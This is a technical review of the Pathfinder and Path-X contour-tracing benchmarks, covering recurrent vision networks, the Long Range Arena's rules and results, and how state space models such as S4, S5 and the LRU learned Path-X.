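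But when the same network ran for 40 steps, its labels became inaccurate. Its state kept changing after the sixth step, and the information about the path was lost. A training penalty that pushed the network toward a stable final state prevented this. After training on 14-paddle paths, the stabilised networks also did far better than the ordinary hGRU on paths of 20 and 25 paddles.

Veerabadran and colleagues gave their networks a learned stopping rule instead. After each step, the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops when the scores add up to almost 1. The answer comes from an average of the states so far, weighted by the halting scores. An extra term in the training objective encourages early stopping.

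Their best network, LocRNN, has two groups of units at every position. Both exchange information with their neighbours, but only one passes its activity on to the output. After training on a mixture of paths with up to 18 paddles, LocRNN scored 92.9% on 21 paddles and 85.8% on 24. A more standard convolutional version of the gated recurrent unit scored 82.6% and 74.1%. Each figure averages three random starts, and the results for 24 paddles varied so much between starts that LocRNN's lead there could be due to chance.

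The networks ran longer on longer paths. LocRNN typically stopped after four to six steps on 9-paddle images and used nine on most of the 21- and 24-paddle images. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as more computation than the networks had ever used in training, but nine steps was still within the limit of 12 they had allowed during training. The stopping rule therefore adapts to unfamiliar images, but the network may not be able to keep tracing indefinitely, since accuracy was already falling on paths only a third longer than the longest in training.

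The comparison with feedforward networks is also incomplete. A 30-layer ResNet scored 50% on the longer paths, but it had failed to learn even the training lengths. Veerabadran and colleagues had matched its parameter count to the recurrent networks', which made it much smaller than the feedforward networks that solve Pathfinder. A fairer test of extrapolation would use a large ResNet that had learned 18-paddle paths.

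They also tested the stabilised network from 2020. It learned shorter paths but scored exactly 50.0% on paths of both 21 and 24 paddles, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that stability helps with longer paths. One possible explanation is that the output stage averages activity over the whole image before comparing it with a threshold. Longer paths could push this average to the same side of the threshold every time. The network would then give every image the same answer and score exactly 50%, even if it still traced some paths correctly. The 2020 experiment required a label at every pixel, so it would not have had this problem.

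A more recent experiment suggests that recurrence isn't enough for this kind of extrapolation. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) used images of scattered switches. In one task, arrows connect the switches, and the model must follow them while counting up or down, reversing direction at every pressed switch. They trained the models on 2 to 10 switches and tested them on up to 20.

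Madan and colleagues' recurrent network receives a small part of the image in detail and a wider area at low resolution, then selects the next location to view. It stayed accurate on the longer chains. In a simpler task, determining whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even, the same network did worse on longer problems when it received the whole image at once. Madan and colleagues argue that a global view lets a model learn shortcuts that work only for the lengths it was trained on.

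The hGRU and LocRNN also update locally, combining only nearby positions at each step. But the network in this experiment received much more supervision than a Pathfinder label provides. It learned from examples of where to look at each step and from labels for the switch in view.

### Attention and image-wide kernels

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and applies self-attention to them. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 160 by 160 image becomes 100 patches. In principle, the network could link the patches along a path quickly by joining neighbouring pieces in one layer and the resulting pairs in the next. The linked length doubles with each layer, so five layers are enough for a chain of 24 links. However, training from scratch might not find this solution. The 2018 experiment gives a slight reason for doubt, because shallow convolutional networks still did poorly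 when given an operation that let all positions interact.

Recent work on vision transformers also uses repeated steps, though on other visual reasoning tasks. A looped vision transformer applies the same layers several times, much as a recurrent network does. *LoopSight* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which such a network reaches a correct answer and then loses it as the loop continues, like the hGRU beyond its sixth step. To prevent this, Wang, Wu and colleagues store the prediction in a separate memory. A gate controls which parts of the memory change at each pass, while the rest of the network's state can change freely.

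Vision models trained on photographs are also weak at contour grouping. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compares many such models with people on fragmented images, made either of short segments that show the contour's direction or of dots that don't. Models that gained more from the segments generally did better overall, and training on fragmented images increased this gain. The test doesn't require finding which of two similar lines connects two points, as Pathfinder does, but the results suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to Pathfinder's artificial drawings.

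Feedforward networks can cover the whole image without attention if their kernels are large enough, but larger kernels usually need more weights. In *Modelling Long Range Dependencies in ND*, Knigge, Romero and colleagues (2023) avoided this with a small network that takes a position as input and outputs the kernel's weight at that position, so the number of parameters doesn't depend on the kernel's size.

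They tested this design on the 32 by 32 images of the Long Range Arena. A version with 2 million parameters reached 96.0%, and one with only 200,000 reached 94.8%. These small images are easier in some ways than the originals, so the scores can't be compared directly with those from 2018. But the results show that a feedforward network can do well on a form of Pathfinder without tens of millions of parameters.

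Knigge and colleagues report that an 18-layer ResNet could not solve the same images, and they blame the layers that shrink the image. A standard 18-layer ResNet reduces width and height by a factor of 32, so a 32 by 32 image would shrink to a single position, while a 150 by 150 image would keep a grid of about 5 by 5. The larger grid may be why the same type of network learned 9-paddle paths in Veerabadran and de Sa's experiment.

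The same design also works on flattened images, using a one-dimensional kernel. On the same Pathfinder images, the larger version's accuracy fell from 96.0% with the two-dimensional kernel to 91.5% with the one-dimensional kernel, about doubling its errors.

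## Pathfinder as a sequence of pixels in the Long Range Arena

Every model in the Long Range Arena receives a Pathfinder image as a single sequence of pixels, read row by row from the top left corner. If the image is *W* pixels wide and rows, columns and positions are numbered from 0, the pixel in row *r* and column *c* is at position *Wr* + *c*. In a 32 by 32 image, the pixel in row 5 and column 7 is at position 167, and the one below it is at position 199.

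Suppose the two markers are in the same column, 20 rows apart. In the 32 by 32 image, they are 640 positions apart in the sequence. At Path-X size, the markers in the same picture are 80 rows apart and each row takes 128 positions, so the distance grows to 10,240. For markers 20 columns apart in the same row, the distance grows only from 20 positions to 80.

A model that reads the sequence in order gets a slice of every line that crosses a row before it reaches the next row. The two arms of a U-shaped path therefore look like separate lines until the model reaches the bottom. One way to solve the task is to label each line in the current row, carry the labels down to the next row, and merge two labels when their lines meet. Most links in this method span about 32 positions, or a few times that where there is a gap between paddles. So even if the markers are 640 positions apart, the model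 has to keep track of many shorter links rather than relate two elements at that distance in a single step.

For a convolutional model, the shorter links have a regular pattern. A 3 by 3 filter on a 32-pixel-wide image corresponds to a one-dimensional kernel with nine nonzero weights, at distances of 0, 1, 31, 32 and 33 in both directions. This kernel spans 67 positions, or 259 on a Path-X image. Knigge and colleagues found that their network learned similar kernels from flattened digits and photographs. The kernels became very long and periodic, and picked out pixels that are neighbours in two dimensions.

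Sequence distance matters much less in a plain transformer, because self-attention has no built-in order. Only a position code added to each pixel tells the model where that pixel is. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) cut images into small squares and fed them to several models in six orders. A vision transformer with full attention scored about the same in every order. Transformer-XL, which processes a sequence in segments, gained 1.9 percentage points on one dataset with a column-by-column order and lost 6.4 points with a spiral order.

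If a transformer learns its position codes from scratch, shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way should make no difference on average. A 128 by 128 image is still harder than a 32 by 32 image because there is more layout to learn. It has 16,256 pairs of vertical neighbours, compared with 992 in the smaller image.

### The other tasks and the rules

Yi Tay, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google built the *Long Range Arena* to compare transformers that replace full attention with methods that need less computation. By 2020 there were many of these models, but researchers had tested them on different tasks. Some had also pretrained their models, so their scores reflected the pretraining as well as the design.

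The suite has six design aims. Its tasks should work with any efficient transformer, so none requires generating text, which some of these models can't do. The setup should be simple, without pretraining or data augmentation. The tasks should be difficult enough to leave room for improvement, have long inputs, and test a range of abilities. Researchers without an industrial computing budget should be able to run them.

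Besides Pathfinder and Path-X, there are four tasks:

- ListOps: The input is a nested list of operations on digits, up to about 2,000 symbols long. A very short example would be the maximum of 2, 7 and the minimum of 9 and 4. The answer is a single digit, in this case 7.
- Text: The model reads a film review of up to 4,000 bytes, one character at a time, and decides whether it is positive or negative. It has to learn from the labels how characters form words.
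- Retrieval: The model reads 4,000 bytes from each of two scientific papers and decides whether a citation links them. It has to compress each paper separately before comparing them.
- Image: The model sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The photographs are grey and flattened into 1,024 pixels.

Researchers can copy the published *Long Range Arena* scores into a new comparison if they match the size of the old models, don't use pretraining, and don't change the basic setup of a task, such as by feeding in whole words instead of characters. The documentation allows up to 10% more parameters than the plain transformer has. *LeaPformer* (2024) explains that some designs can't work properly without extra parameters. Researchers may also choose their own model size and settings, but then they have to rerun the older models.

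### Why models get no help with the image layout

The rules also forbid adding spatial information to the images or putting a small convolutional network in front of the model. Tay and colleagues wanted to test whether models that process sequences of separate symbols could learn the two-dimensional layout by themselves. The Image task also represents each pixel's brightness as one of 256 separate symbols, so the input doesn't show that brightness 200 is close to brightness 201.

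On the Image task, the plain transformer scored 42.44%. It scored 61.72% with position codes that reflect the two-dimensional layout, and 75.32% with a 3 by 3 convolution in place of the usual first layer. A convolutional network that received the photographs as images scored 89.21%, so the single convolution closed about 70% of the gap between the plain transformer and that network. The convolution helps the model in two ways, by combining neighbouring pixels and by treating brightness as a number.

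The 2020 study has no matching experiment for Pathfinder, but the same restriction applies. A model has only yes-or-no labels from which to learn both how the image is laid out and how to follow a line. If it fails, the score doesn't show which part it failed to learn. The restriction still makes sense for a test of general sequence models, because a model with the layout built in could do well using knowledge that wouldn't help with text or sound.

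Later studies haven't always represented pixels as symbols. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) describes Pathfinder inputs as numbers between −1 and 1, so the input itself encodes which pixels are brighter. *Classification of Long Sequential Data using Circular Dilated Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same pixels as an alphabet of 256 symbols. This difference between setups with the same name probably matters less for Pathfinder than it would for photographs, because Pathfinder images are mostly black and white.

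### The results of 2020

Tay and colleagues tested the plain transformer and ten cheaper variants. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performer | 18.01 | 65.40 | 53.82 | 42.77 | 77.05 | 51.41 |
| Linformer | 35.70 | 53.94 | 52.27 | 38.56 | 76.34 | 51.36 |
| Linear Transformer | 16.13 | 65.90 | 53.09 | 42.34 | 75.30 | 50.55 |
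| BigBird | 36.05 | 64.02 | 59.29 | 40.83 | 74.87 | 55.01 |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.07 | 63.58 | 59.59 | 44.24 | 71.71 | 51.24 |
| Transformer | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 | 42.44 | 71.40 | 54.39 |
| Longformer | 35.63 | 62.85 | 56.89 | 42.22 | 69.71 | 53.46 |
| Synthesizer | 36.99 | 61.68 | 54.67 | 41.61 | 69.45 | 52.88 |
| Reformer | 37.27 | 56.10 | 53.40 | 38.07 | 68.50 | 50.67 |
| Sinkhorn Transformer | 33.67 | 61.20 | 53.83 | 41.23 | 67.45 | 51.48 |
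| Local attention | 15.82 | 52.98 | 53.39 | 41.46 | 66.63 | 46.06 |

The published average for the Sinkhorn Transformer is 51.39, but its five scores average 51.48. This 0.09-point correction moves the model ahead of the Performer.

On Pathfinder, even the Performer scored only a little more than halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. The local attention model splits the sequence into separate blocks, and a pixel can attend only to others in its own block. Unless the blocks covered much of the image, the model had no good way to follow a line from end to end, yet it was still right two times out of three. Some of the accuracy above 50% may therefore come from clues that don't require tracing.

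None of the models did better than chance on Path-X. Tay and colleagues found this intriguing because Path-X is essentially Pathfinder with longer sequences. Models that had already learned Pathfinder also failed when tested on Path-X, but flattening the images makes this transfer very hard. In a 32-pixel-wide image, the pixel directly above is 32 positions back in the sequence. In a 128-pixel-wide image, the pixel 32 positions back is usually in the same row, a quarter of the image's width to the left. A model that had learned to link rows in the small images would therefore link the wrong pixels in the large ones.

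The benchmark also compared speed and memory use, since these models were designed to save computation. On texts of 4,000 bytes, the Performer trained 5.7 times as fast as the plain transformer and used about a ninth of the memory. BigBird had the best average accuracy but trained only 1.1 times as fast as the plain transformer.

All the models had the same basic settings. On Pathfinder, each had four layers and trained for 200 passes through the data. Tay and colleagues warned that tuning each model could change the ranking, and that their results were "not meant to be a final authoritative document" on which model is best.

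Later results support the warning. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) reports that a transformer with a newer position encoding scored 78.65% on Retrieval, 21 points above the 2020 score, and 45.05% on ListOps. Its Pathfinder score, 70.26%, was about the same as in 2020. *FLARE* (2025) also lists the plain transformer at about 77% on Retrieval and 71% on Pathfinder, but it lists the Performer, the best Pathfinder model of 2020, at only 53.83%. Another model in the same table scored 9.86% on Image, which is about chance for ten categories, so some of these low scores may reflect failed training runs.

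*Combiner* (2021) reports that its team could not reproduce the Pathfinder scores with the released code, and that contacting the benchmark's creators did not resolve the problem. The team then reran all the models on a different Pathfinder setting, apparently one of intermediate difficulty. They also found that some models did better when the final answer came from an average over all positions, and others when it came from one special position. This choice has little to do with distant dependencies, but it can affect which model scores highest.

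### Required attention span

Tay and colleagues wanted a number for how far a model has to look in each task. They took their best plain transformer for the task and measured how far apart positions were when one attended to the other. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j* in a sequence of length *n*, the average distance is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ |*i* − *j*|

They averaged this over all the model's attention modules and 1,000 validation examples, and called the result the required attention span. It was fairly high for every task, which they took as a sign that the tasks need more than local information.

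The word "required" is too strong because the measure shows where one trained model attended, and a different model might solve the same task by attending to nearer positions. Tay and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

A large average attention distance doesn't show that the model has learned to use distant information. If a model spreads its attention evenly over the whole sequence, the average distance is about a third of the sequence length, or 341 positions for a Pathfinder image and about 1,333 for a text of 4,000 bytes. A model that hasn't learned which positions matter would therefore seem to need a very long span. This is a concern for Retrieval, where the transformer scored 57.46% and chance is 50%, so its attention is poor evidence of the span the task needs.

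In the 2022 paper *Classification of Long Sequential Data using Circular Dilated Convolutional Neural Networks*, an ordinary convolutional network scored 87% on Text and 83% on Retrieval, far above the transformers of 2020, but only 56% on Pathfinder. The study also suggests that Text and Retrieval depend mainly on local patterns. Later tests with small kernels examined more directly how much long-range context each task needs.

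### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

Three of the suite's creators soon used it as an example of how fragile rankings can be. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated models' average scores for different combinations of tasks and compared the top three each time.

Across all five scored tasks, the top three models are BigBird, the Transformer and Longformer, although BigBird doesn't lead on any single task. Without Pathfinder, the Transformer moves ahead of BigBird. Without ListOps, the Sparse Transformer rises from eighth to first, followed by the Performer and BigBird.

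ListOps has this much influence because its scores vary the most. Seven models scored between 33% and 38%, and the other four scored below 19%. On Image, only about six points separate the best model from the worst. A simple average counts a point the same on every task, so a model in the lower ListOps group can hardly make up the difference elsewhere.

However, without ListOps, the averages of the top three models differ by less than 0.03 points, so a second training run could easily change their order. BigBird stays in the top three whichever single task is left out. The more important change without ListOps is the plain transformer's drop from second place to fifth.

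Dehghani and colleagues argue that researchers may end up favouring designs that happen to suit the standard tasks. A simple precaution for anyone interested in distant dependencies is to look at the Pathfinder score separately, because the average also includes tasks that test other things. A model can raise its average by several points by handling brackets in ListOps, without getting any better at tracing a line.

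A model that guesses at random would average 34% on the five scored tasks. *H-Transformer-1D* (2021) instead lists this average as 44%, which is the sum of the chance accuracies for all six tasks, including Path-X, divided by five.

### Who still reports these scores

The creators archived the code in February 2025, but researchers still use the benchmark regularly, often for its original purpose. *LUNA* (2025) follows the official settings and replaces only the attention module. *Flexformer* (2026) and *MixFormer* (2026) test new linear transformers, whose computational requirements grow in proportion to the sequence length. *Preconditioned Attention* (2026) compares an existing approximation of attention with and without a modification. *LapMerge* (2026) tests a method that merges parts of the input, reducing the 1,024 pixels of a Pathfinder image to 102 elements.

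Other researchers use the benchmark for recurrent and state space models. *LongSpike* (2026) applies it to spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) uses the tasks to study how training affects a model's accuracy. The training it studies includes a kind of pretraining that the 2020 rules would have excluded.

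Papers draw different conclusions from similar tasks. *MixFormer* treats its high average as evidence that it models long-range dependencies well. *FLARE++* (2026) points out that the tasks favour models that focus on nearby elements, and uses the scores only to check whether a design for physics simulations also works on other data. This is the safer reading of an average, because an ordinary convolutional network does well on Text and Retrieval.

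In a controlled comparison, *Naju* (2026) trains a new state space model and two versions of Mamba, an established state space model, under the same conditions, with three random starts each. Older published scores are higher on several tasks, especially Image and Pathfinder, but they come from different settings, and *Naju* does not claim to beat them.

Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues (2026), in *WaveSSM*, still use the plain transformer's 2020 scores as a baseline. On Retrieval, the transformer scores 57.46% and the best version of their model scores 91.97%. Later transformers reached 77% to 79%, and comparing against those would cut the lead by more than half. The comparison with S4, an earlier state space model, is more informative. Their model beats S4 on ListOps, Text, Retrieval and Image, and its best version is slightly ahead on Pathfinder. But three of the eight versions failed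 to learn Pathfinder at all, and three others scored between 62% and 74%.

Many recent studies leave out the hardest tasks. *LapMerge* and *Naju* don't include Path-X. *Shared Phase and Retention Control for Efficient Adaptive Spectral Recurrence* (2026) doesn't test its new recurrent design on Pathfinder or Path-X, and *SeRpEnt* (2025) leaves out all the image tasks. An average over the remaining tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can follow a line through a long sequence.

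Path-X still reveals differences between models when researchers include it. All eight versions of *WaveSSM* failed on it, while the version of S4 in the same table scored 96.35%. *Complex-Valued Phase-Coherent Transformer* (2026) tests a new type of transformer on Path-X under the original rules and credits S4 as the first model to solve the task.

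## How state space models learned Path-X

No model did better than chance on Path-X for about a year after its release. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) then introduced S4, a state space model that scored 88%. S4 has no attention and receives no information about the width of the image. Its core is a linear recurrence, which would normally lose information about the top of the image long before it reached the bottom.

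### The recurrence and its kernel

A state space model reads a sequence of numbers *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and keeps a state *x*, which is a list of *N* numbers. At step *n*, it updates the state and calculates an output *y*:

*x*ₙ = *A* *x*ₙ₋₁ + *B* *u*ₙ

*y*ₙ = *C* *x*ₙ

The matrix *A* determines how the old state carries over, *B* adds the new input, and *C* turns the state into an output. If the state starts at zero, the first three outputs are

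*y*₀ = *CB* *u*₀

*y*₁ = *CAB* *u*₀ + *CB* *u*₁

*y*₂ = *CA*²*B* *u*₀ + *CAB* *u*₁ + *CB* *u*₂

Each step further back adds one factor of *A*. An input from *k* steps ago therefore has the weight *K*ₖ = *CA*ᵏ*B* wherever it is in the sequence. The output at step *n* is the sum of *K*ₖ*u*ₙ₋ₖ over all *k* from 0 to *n*, which is a convolution with a kernel as long as the sequence. On Path-X the kernel has 16,384 weights, but they are all computed from the same *A*, *B* and *C*, so a larger image doesn't require more parameters.

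Computing this convolution directly, by multiplying each pixel by a weight for every later position, would take about 134 million multiplications per kernel on Path-X. The fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for long convolutions, needs only a small multiple of 229,000 operations. Selective models such as Mamba can't use it because their recurrence changes with the input.

A linear recurrence can't solve Pathfinder alone, because a weighted sum of pixel values can't determine whether two circles are connected. S4 therefore alternates linear and nonlinear operations. Each layer runs a small state space model with its own kernel for each feature, then mixes the features at every position and applies a nonlinear function. A network with six layers of 256 features, a common size for the Long Range Arena, has 1,536 of these models.

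### What the step size does

The S4 equations start out in continuous time, as *x*′(*t*) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*), where *x*′ is the rate at which the state changes. The model treats the pixels as samples of a continuous signal, taken at intervals of Δ, the step size. Discretisation converts *A* into the matrix *Ā* that the recurrence applies at each step. One rule is *Ā* = exp(Δ*A*). S4 uses another, the bilinear rule, where *I* is the identity matrix:

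*Ā* = (*I* − Δ*A*/2)⁻¹(*I* + Δ*A*/2)

The two rules nearly agree when Δ is small.

If the state is a single number and *A* = −1/2, the exponential rule multiplies the state by *e* to the power −Δ/2 at each step, so an input fades to 37% of its strength after 2/Δ steps. That is 20 steps for Δ = 0.1 and 20,000 steps for Δ = 0.0001. A smaller Δ therefore gives the model a longer memory. S4 learns Δ during training, but it draws the starting values at random from a range, so each layer begins with a mixture of short and long memories.

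The starting values matter because small differences compound over thousands of steps. If a state keeps 0.999 of its value at each step, about 0.00005 of a signal is left after 10,000 steps. If it keeps 0.9999, about 0.37 is left, roughly 8,000 times as much. Because of the vanishing gradient problem, a model that starts at 0.999 also gets only a weak gradient toward 0.9999.

### What HiPPO adds

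Slow decay alone isn't enough to solve Path-X. If the state is a single number that keeps 0.9999 of its value at each step, it holds a fading sum of the pixels so far. This sum roughly measures how much white the image contains, but not where the white pixels are. Adding more numbers with similar decay rates mostly stores the same sum.

S4 avoids this by starting from a matrix that comes from an earlier theory of memory called HiPPO, for high-order polynomial projection operators. If *n* and *k* number the rows and columns from 0, the entries are

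- −√(2*n* + 1) √(2*k* + 1) below the diagonal, where *n* > *k*
- −(*n* + 1) on the diagonal
- 0 above the diagonal

With this matrix and a matching *B*, each number in the state weights the past differently. The first number gives an input from time *t* ago the weight *e*⁻ᵗ, so it is a fading sum like the one above. The second gives it the weight √3(2*e*⁻ᵗ − 1)*e*⁻ᵗ, which is positive for recent inputs and negative for those older than about 0.69, or about 6,900 steps at Δ = 0.0001. The model can combine the two numbers to distinguish recent white pixels from much older ones. The weights for later numbers change sign more often, which lets the model determine more precisely when each input arrived.

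In an earlier state space model, replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on flattened images of handwritten digits from 60% to 98%. Gu and colleagues then compared starting matrices on flattened colour photographs. When they allowed training to change the matrix, every version reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points. A good starting matrix therefore helped the model to generalise. They used small networks and didn't repeat the comparison on Path-X, so it supports their explanation of S4's success there only indirectly.

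Using the HiPPO matrix also took a lot of time and memory. Computing the kernel requires thousands of powers of *A*, which is easy only if *A* is diagonal, meaning that all its entries off the diagonal are zero. In theory the HiPPO matrix can be converted to this form, but for a state of *N* numbers, the conversion involves values as large as 2 to the power 4*N*/3. When *N* is 64, that is about 5 × 10²⁵, and rounding errors ruin the result. S4 splits the matrix into a part that converts safely and a simple correction, the product of one column and one row, which a special algorithm handles separately. S4 was up to 30 times as fast as the earlier model and used up to 400 times less memory.

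### Two sets of S4 scores

Papers usually credit S4 with 94.20% on Pathfinder, 96.35% on Path-X and an average of 86.09% across the Long Range Arena. Those figures come from follow-up work in 2022, and later versions of the 2021 S4 paper include them. In the first version, S4 scored 86.05%, 88.10% and 80.48% respectively.

Both versions use the same HiPPO matrix. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) list the changes in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*. The new version processes the sequence in both directions, so a pixel near the top of the image can also receive information from the rows below. It also mixes features through a gate and uses a different learning-rate schedule. Together with new settings, these changes cut the errors on Path-X by more than two thirds.

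This makes it harder to judge S4's successors. If a later model beats the 2021 score by a few points, the gain may come from better training or from reading the input in both directions rather than from a better recurrence.

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent and its main difference from S4. The scores for DSS, S5, the LRU and MEGA are taken from *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models*.

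| Model | Main difference from S4 | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, first version | | 86.05 | 88.10 |
| S4, updated | Both directions, new settings | 94.20 | 96.35 |
| DSS | Diagonal matrix | 84.60 | 87.80 |
| S4D-LegS | Diagonal matrix, HiPPO frequencies | 93.06 | 91.95 |
| S4D-Inv | Diagonal matrix, simple formula close to HiPPO | 93.78 | 92.80 |
| S4D-Lin | Diagonal matrix, evenly spaced frequencies | 93.96 | Chance |
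| S5 | One large state space model per layer | 95.33 | 98.58 |
| LRU | No continuous-time equations | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| MEGA | Moving average combined with attention | 96.01 | 97.98 |

### Which parts of S4 matter

Ankit Gupta found in 2022 that S4 works nearly as well without the correction to its matrix. The resulting model, DSS, has a diagonal matrix, so it doesn't need the special algorithm. Gu and colleagues then explained this result by proving that, as the state grows, the kernels without the correction approach the original HiPPO kernels. This property is special to the HiPPO matrix, since adding a random correction of the same simple form changes the kernels completely.

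They also built a simpler diagonal model, S4D. Each entry on its diagonal starts as −1/2 + *i*ω, which contributes a fading wave to the kernel. The −1/2 determines how fast the wave fades, and ω determines how fast it oscillates. The kernel is a weighted sum of these waves. The three versions in the table differ only in their starting frequencies. S4D-LegS takes them from HiPPO, while S4D-Lin uses the evenly spaced values 0, π, 2π, 3π and so on. S4D-Inv uses a formula that imitates HiPPO, with a few very high frequencies and many low ones:

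ωₙ = (*N*/π)(*N*/(2*n* + 1) − 1)

Many other details made little difference. On Path-X, a small S4D with fewer than 200,000 parameters scored 92.12%. Changing the discretisation rule, fixing *B* or removing the limit on the decay rate moved the score by less than half a point. The frequencies mattered much more. On the flattened photographs, multiplying or dividing them all by 100 lowered the score by 5 to 8 points. Drawing them at random from roughly the same distribution lowered it by less than half a point, so the model needs a suitable spread of frequencies but not exact values.

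Another version kept only decay, with no oscillation. Its diagonal entries were −1, −2, −3 and so on, the eigenvalues of the HiPPO matrix. It can in theory produce the same kernels as S4, but what a model can represent is a poor guide to what it will learn. This version lost more than 5 points on the photographs and 10 on recorded speech, probably because building a detailed kernel from pure decays requires huge weights that nearly cancel out.

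S5, by Jimmy Smith, Andrew Warrington and Scott Linderman, replaces the many small state space models in each layer with a single large one that receives all the features together. It doesn't need the convolution because it computes the recurrence directly, using a method that combines steps in parallel. It scores 98.58% on Path-X, the highest in the table. This suggests that S4's accuracy didn't come from the convolution, which was just a convenient way to train it.

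S5 still depends on its starting frequencies. With frequencies like those of S4D-Inv, it scored 97.54% on Path-X. With evenly spaced ones, it averaged 65.60% and had a standard deviation of 27 points. Two runs at chance (50%) and one at about 97% would produce almost exactly these figures, so the same design may have either solved the task or learned nothing, depending on the random start.

Antonio Orvieto and colleagues went further in 2023 with the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which leaves out the continuous-time equations, and with them the discretisation and the HiPPO matrix. The LRU is a diagonal recurrence whose complex entries all have a magnitude below 1, so the state can't grow without limit. It scored 94.2% on Path-X, which shows that the theory behind S4 is not the only way to find good starting values.

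The LRU needs carefully chosen starting values and an extra normalisation step. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tested an even simpler diagonal recurrence without either. When trained from scratch, it averaged about 77% on ListOps, Text, Image and Path-X, compared with 83% for S4. Pretraining closed most of this gap, so the careful design seems to matter most when a model learns only from the labels.

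SGConv, by Yuhong Li and colleagues, drops the recurrence entirely and builds the long kernel directly. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, describe the two conditions that Li and colleagues found sufficient for good results:

- The number of parameters in the kernel must grow more slowly than the length of the sequence.
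- The weights must become smaller with distance.

SGConv meets both conditions by stretching short kernels over longer distances and scaling them down. For example, if each short kernel has 64 weights and covers twice the distance of the one before, nine of them are enough for Path-X, which takes 576 parameters instead of 16,384. Without this restriction, a network with 1,536 kernels would have to learn 25 million separate weights, and nothing in its design would encourage the weights at distances 5,000 and 5,001 to be similar.

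A model whose kernel decays with distance can still capture distant dependencies, because the decay can be slow and several layers can pass information along in shorter hops. S4 and the LRU also meet both conditions, and SGConv's results in the Long Range Arena were comparable to S4's. This suggests that the recurrence in S4 and the LRU helps mainly by producing kernels that meet these conditions.

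MEGA combines attention with a moving average, which is a very simple recurrence:

*y*ₜ = α*x*ₜ + (1 − αδ)*y*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the input, and α and δ are learned numbers between 0 and 1. An input from *k* steps ago has the weight α(1 − αδ)ᵏ, which shrinks with distance. A single moving average of this kind can't give the pixel directly above more weight than the pixels in between, so the links between rows presumably come from attention. MEGA reached 97.98% on Path-X, while plain attention had scored no better than chance in 2020. Adding a simple preference for nearby elements may explain the improvement, although MEGA also changed other parts of the transformer.

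### How the kernels recover the rows

To solve Path-X, a state space model has to learn from the data that each row is 128 pixels wide. Gu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the trained S4 by arranging each kernel's 16,384 weights in a 128 by 128 square, like an image. In the first layer, the kernels covered only a few nearby rows. In the last layer, they formed regular patterns down whole columns and spanned the entire image.

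Amos and colleagues found the same structure in a different way. They trained S4 to fill in missing pixels and examined its kernels before giving it any yes-or-no labels. For each distance, they took the largest weight across all the kernels in a layer. The peaks lined up with multiples of 128, so the model must have learned the layout from the images alone.

The images contain a strong clue to the row width. A paddle that isn't horizontal covers pixels in several neighbouring rows, so white pixels tend to recur about 128 steps apart. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* measured this by splitting 10,000 flattened images into waves of different frequencies. Waves that repeat every 128 steps were unusually strong, as were waves at multiples of that frequency. The kernels trained on Path-X had peaks at the same spacing, and those trained on the 32-pixel-wide photographs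 had peaks at multiples of 32. ListOps, which has no rows, showed no such pattern.

A further check used photographs whose pixels were all rearranged in the same random order. This preserves the information in each image, but vertical neighbours are no longer a fixed distance apart. S4 scored 65% on the scrambled images, compared with 92% on the normal ones, and several S4D versions also scored about 65%. These results are consistent with the kernels relying on regular spacing, because a kernel applies the same weight at a given distance everywhere in the sequence.

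For the same reason, a kernel can't represent the image layout exactly. The last pixel of one row is one step away from the first pixel of the next in the sequence, although they are on opposite sides of the image. A kernel that links neighbouring pixels in a row also links these two. The error affects only the edges, so it probably does little harm on Path-X.

### A step size that matches the row width

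S4D-Lin did as well as the other versions of S4D on every other task in the Long Range Arena but stayed at chance on Path-X. In August 2025, *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* traced the failure to the model's range of starting values for Δ rather than to its evenly spaced frequencies. With a wider range, the same model scored 96.02%, higher than the other two versions of S4D and nearly as high as S4.

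The usual range for Δ is 0.001 to 0.1. For Path-X, Gu and colleagues originally lowered it to 0.0001 to 0.01, which gives the kernels a longer memory. But in S4D-Lin, Δ also controls how fast the kernel oscillates. The slowest wave has a frequency of π, so it repeats every 2/Δ steps, and all the other waves complete a whole number of cycles in that period. For the period to equal one row of 128 pixels, Δ must be 2/128, or about 0.0156. The lowered range ended just below that value, and the 2025 experiment raised the upper limit to 0.1.

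At Δ = 2/128, the kernel has a useful property whatever the weights in *C*. Over 128 steps, every wave completes a whole number of cycles and fades to 1/*e* of its strength. Under the exponential rule for discretisation, this means that

*K*ₖ₊₁₂₈ = *K*ₖ/*e*

The kernel therefore repeats the same pattern one row up at 37% strength, two rows up at 14%, and so on. The columns are aligned from the start, so the model only has to learn which pattern to detect. At Δ = 0.01, the pattern repeats every 200 steps, which is one row up and 72 columns to the side, so each repeat lands in an unrelated part of the image.

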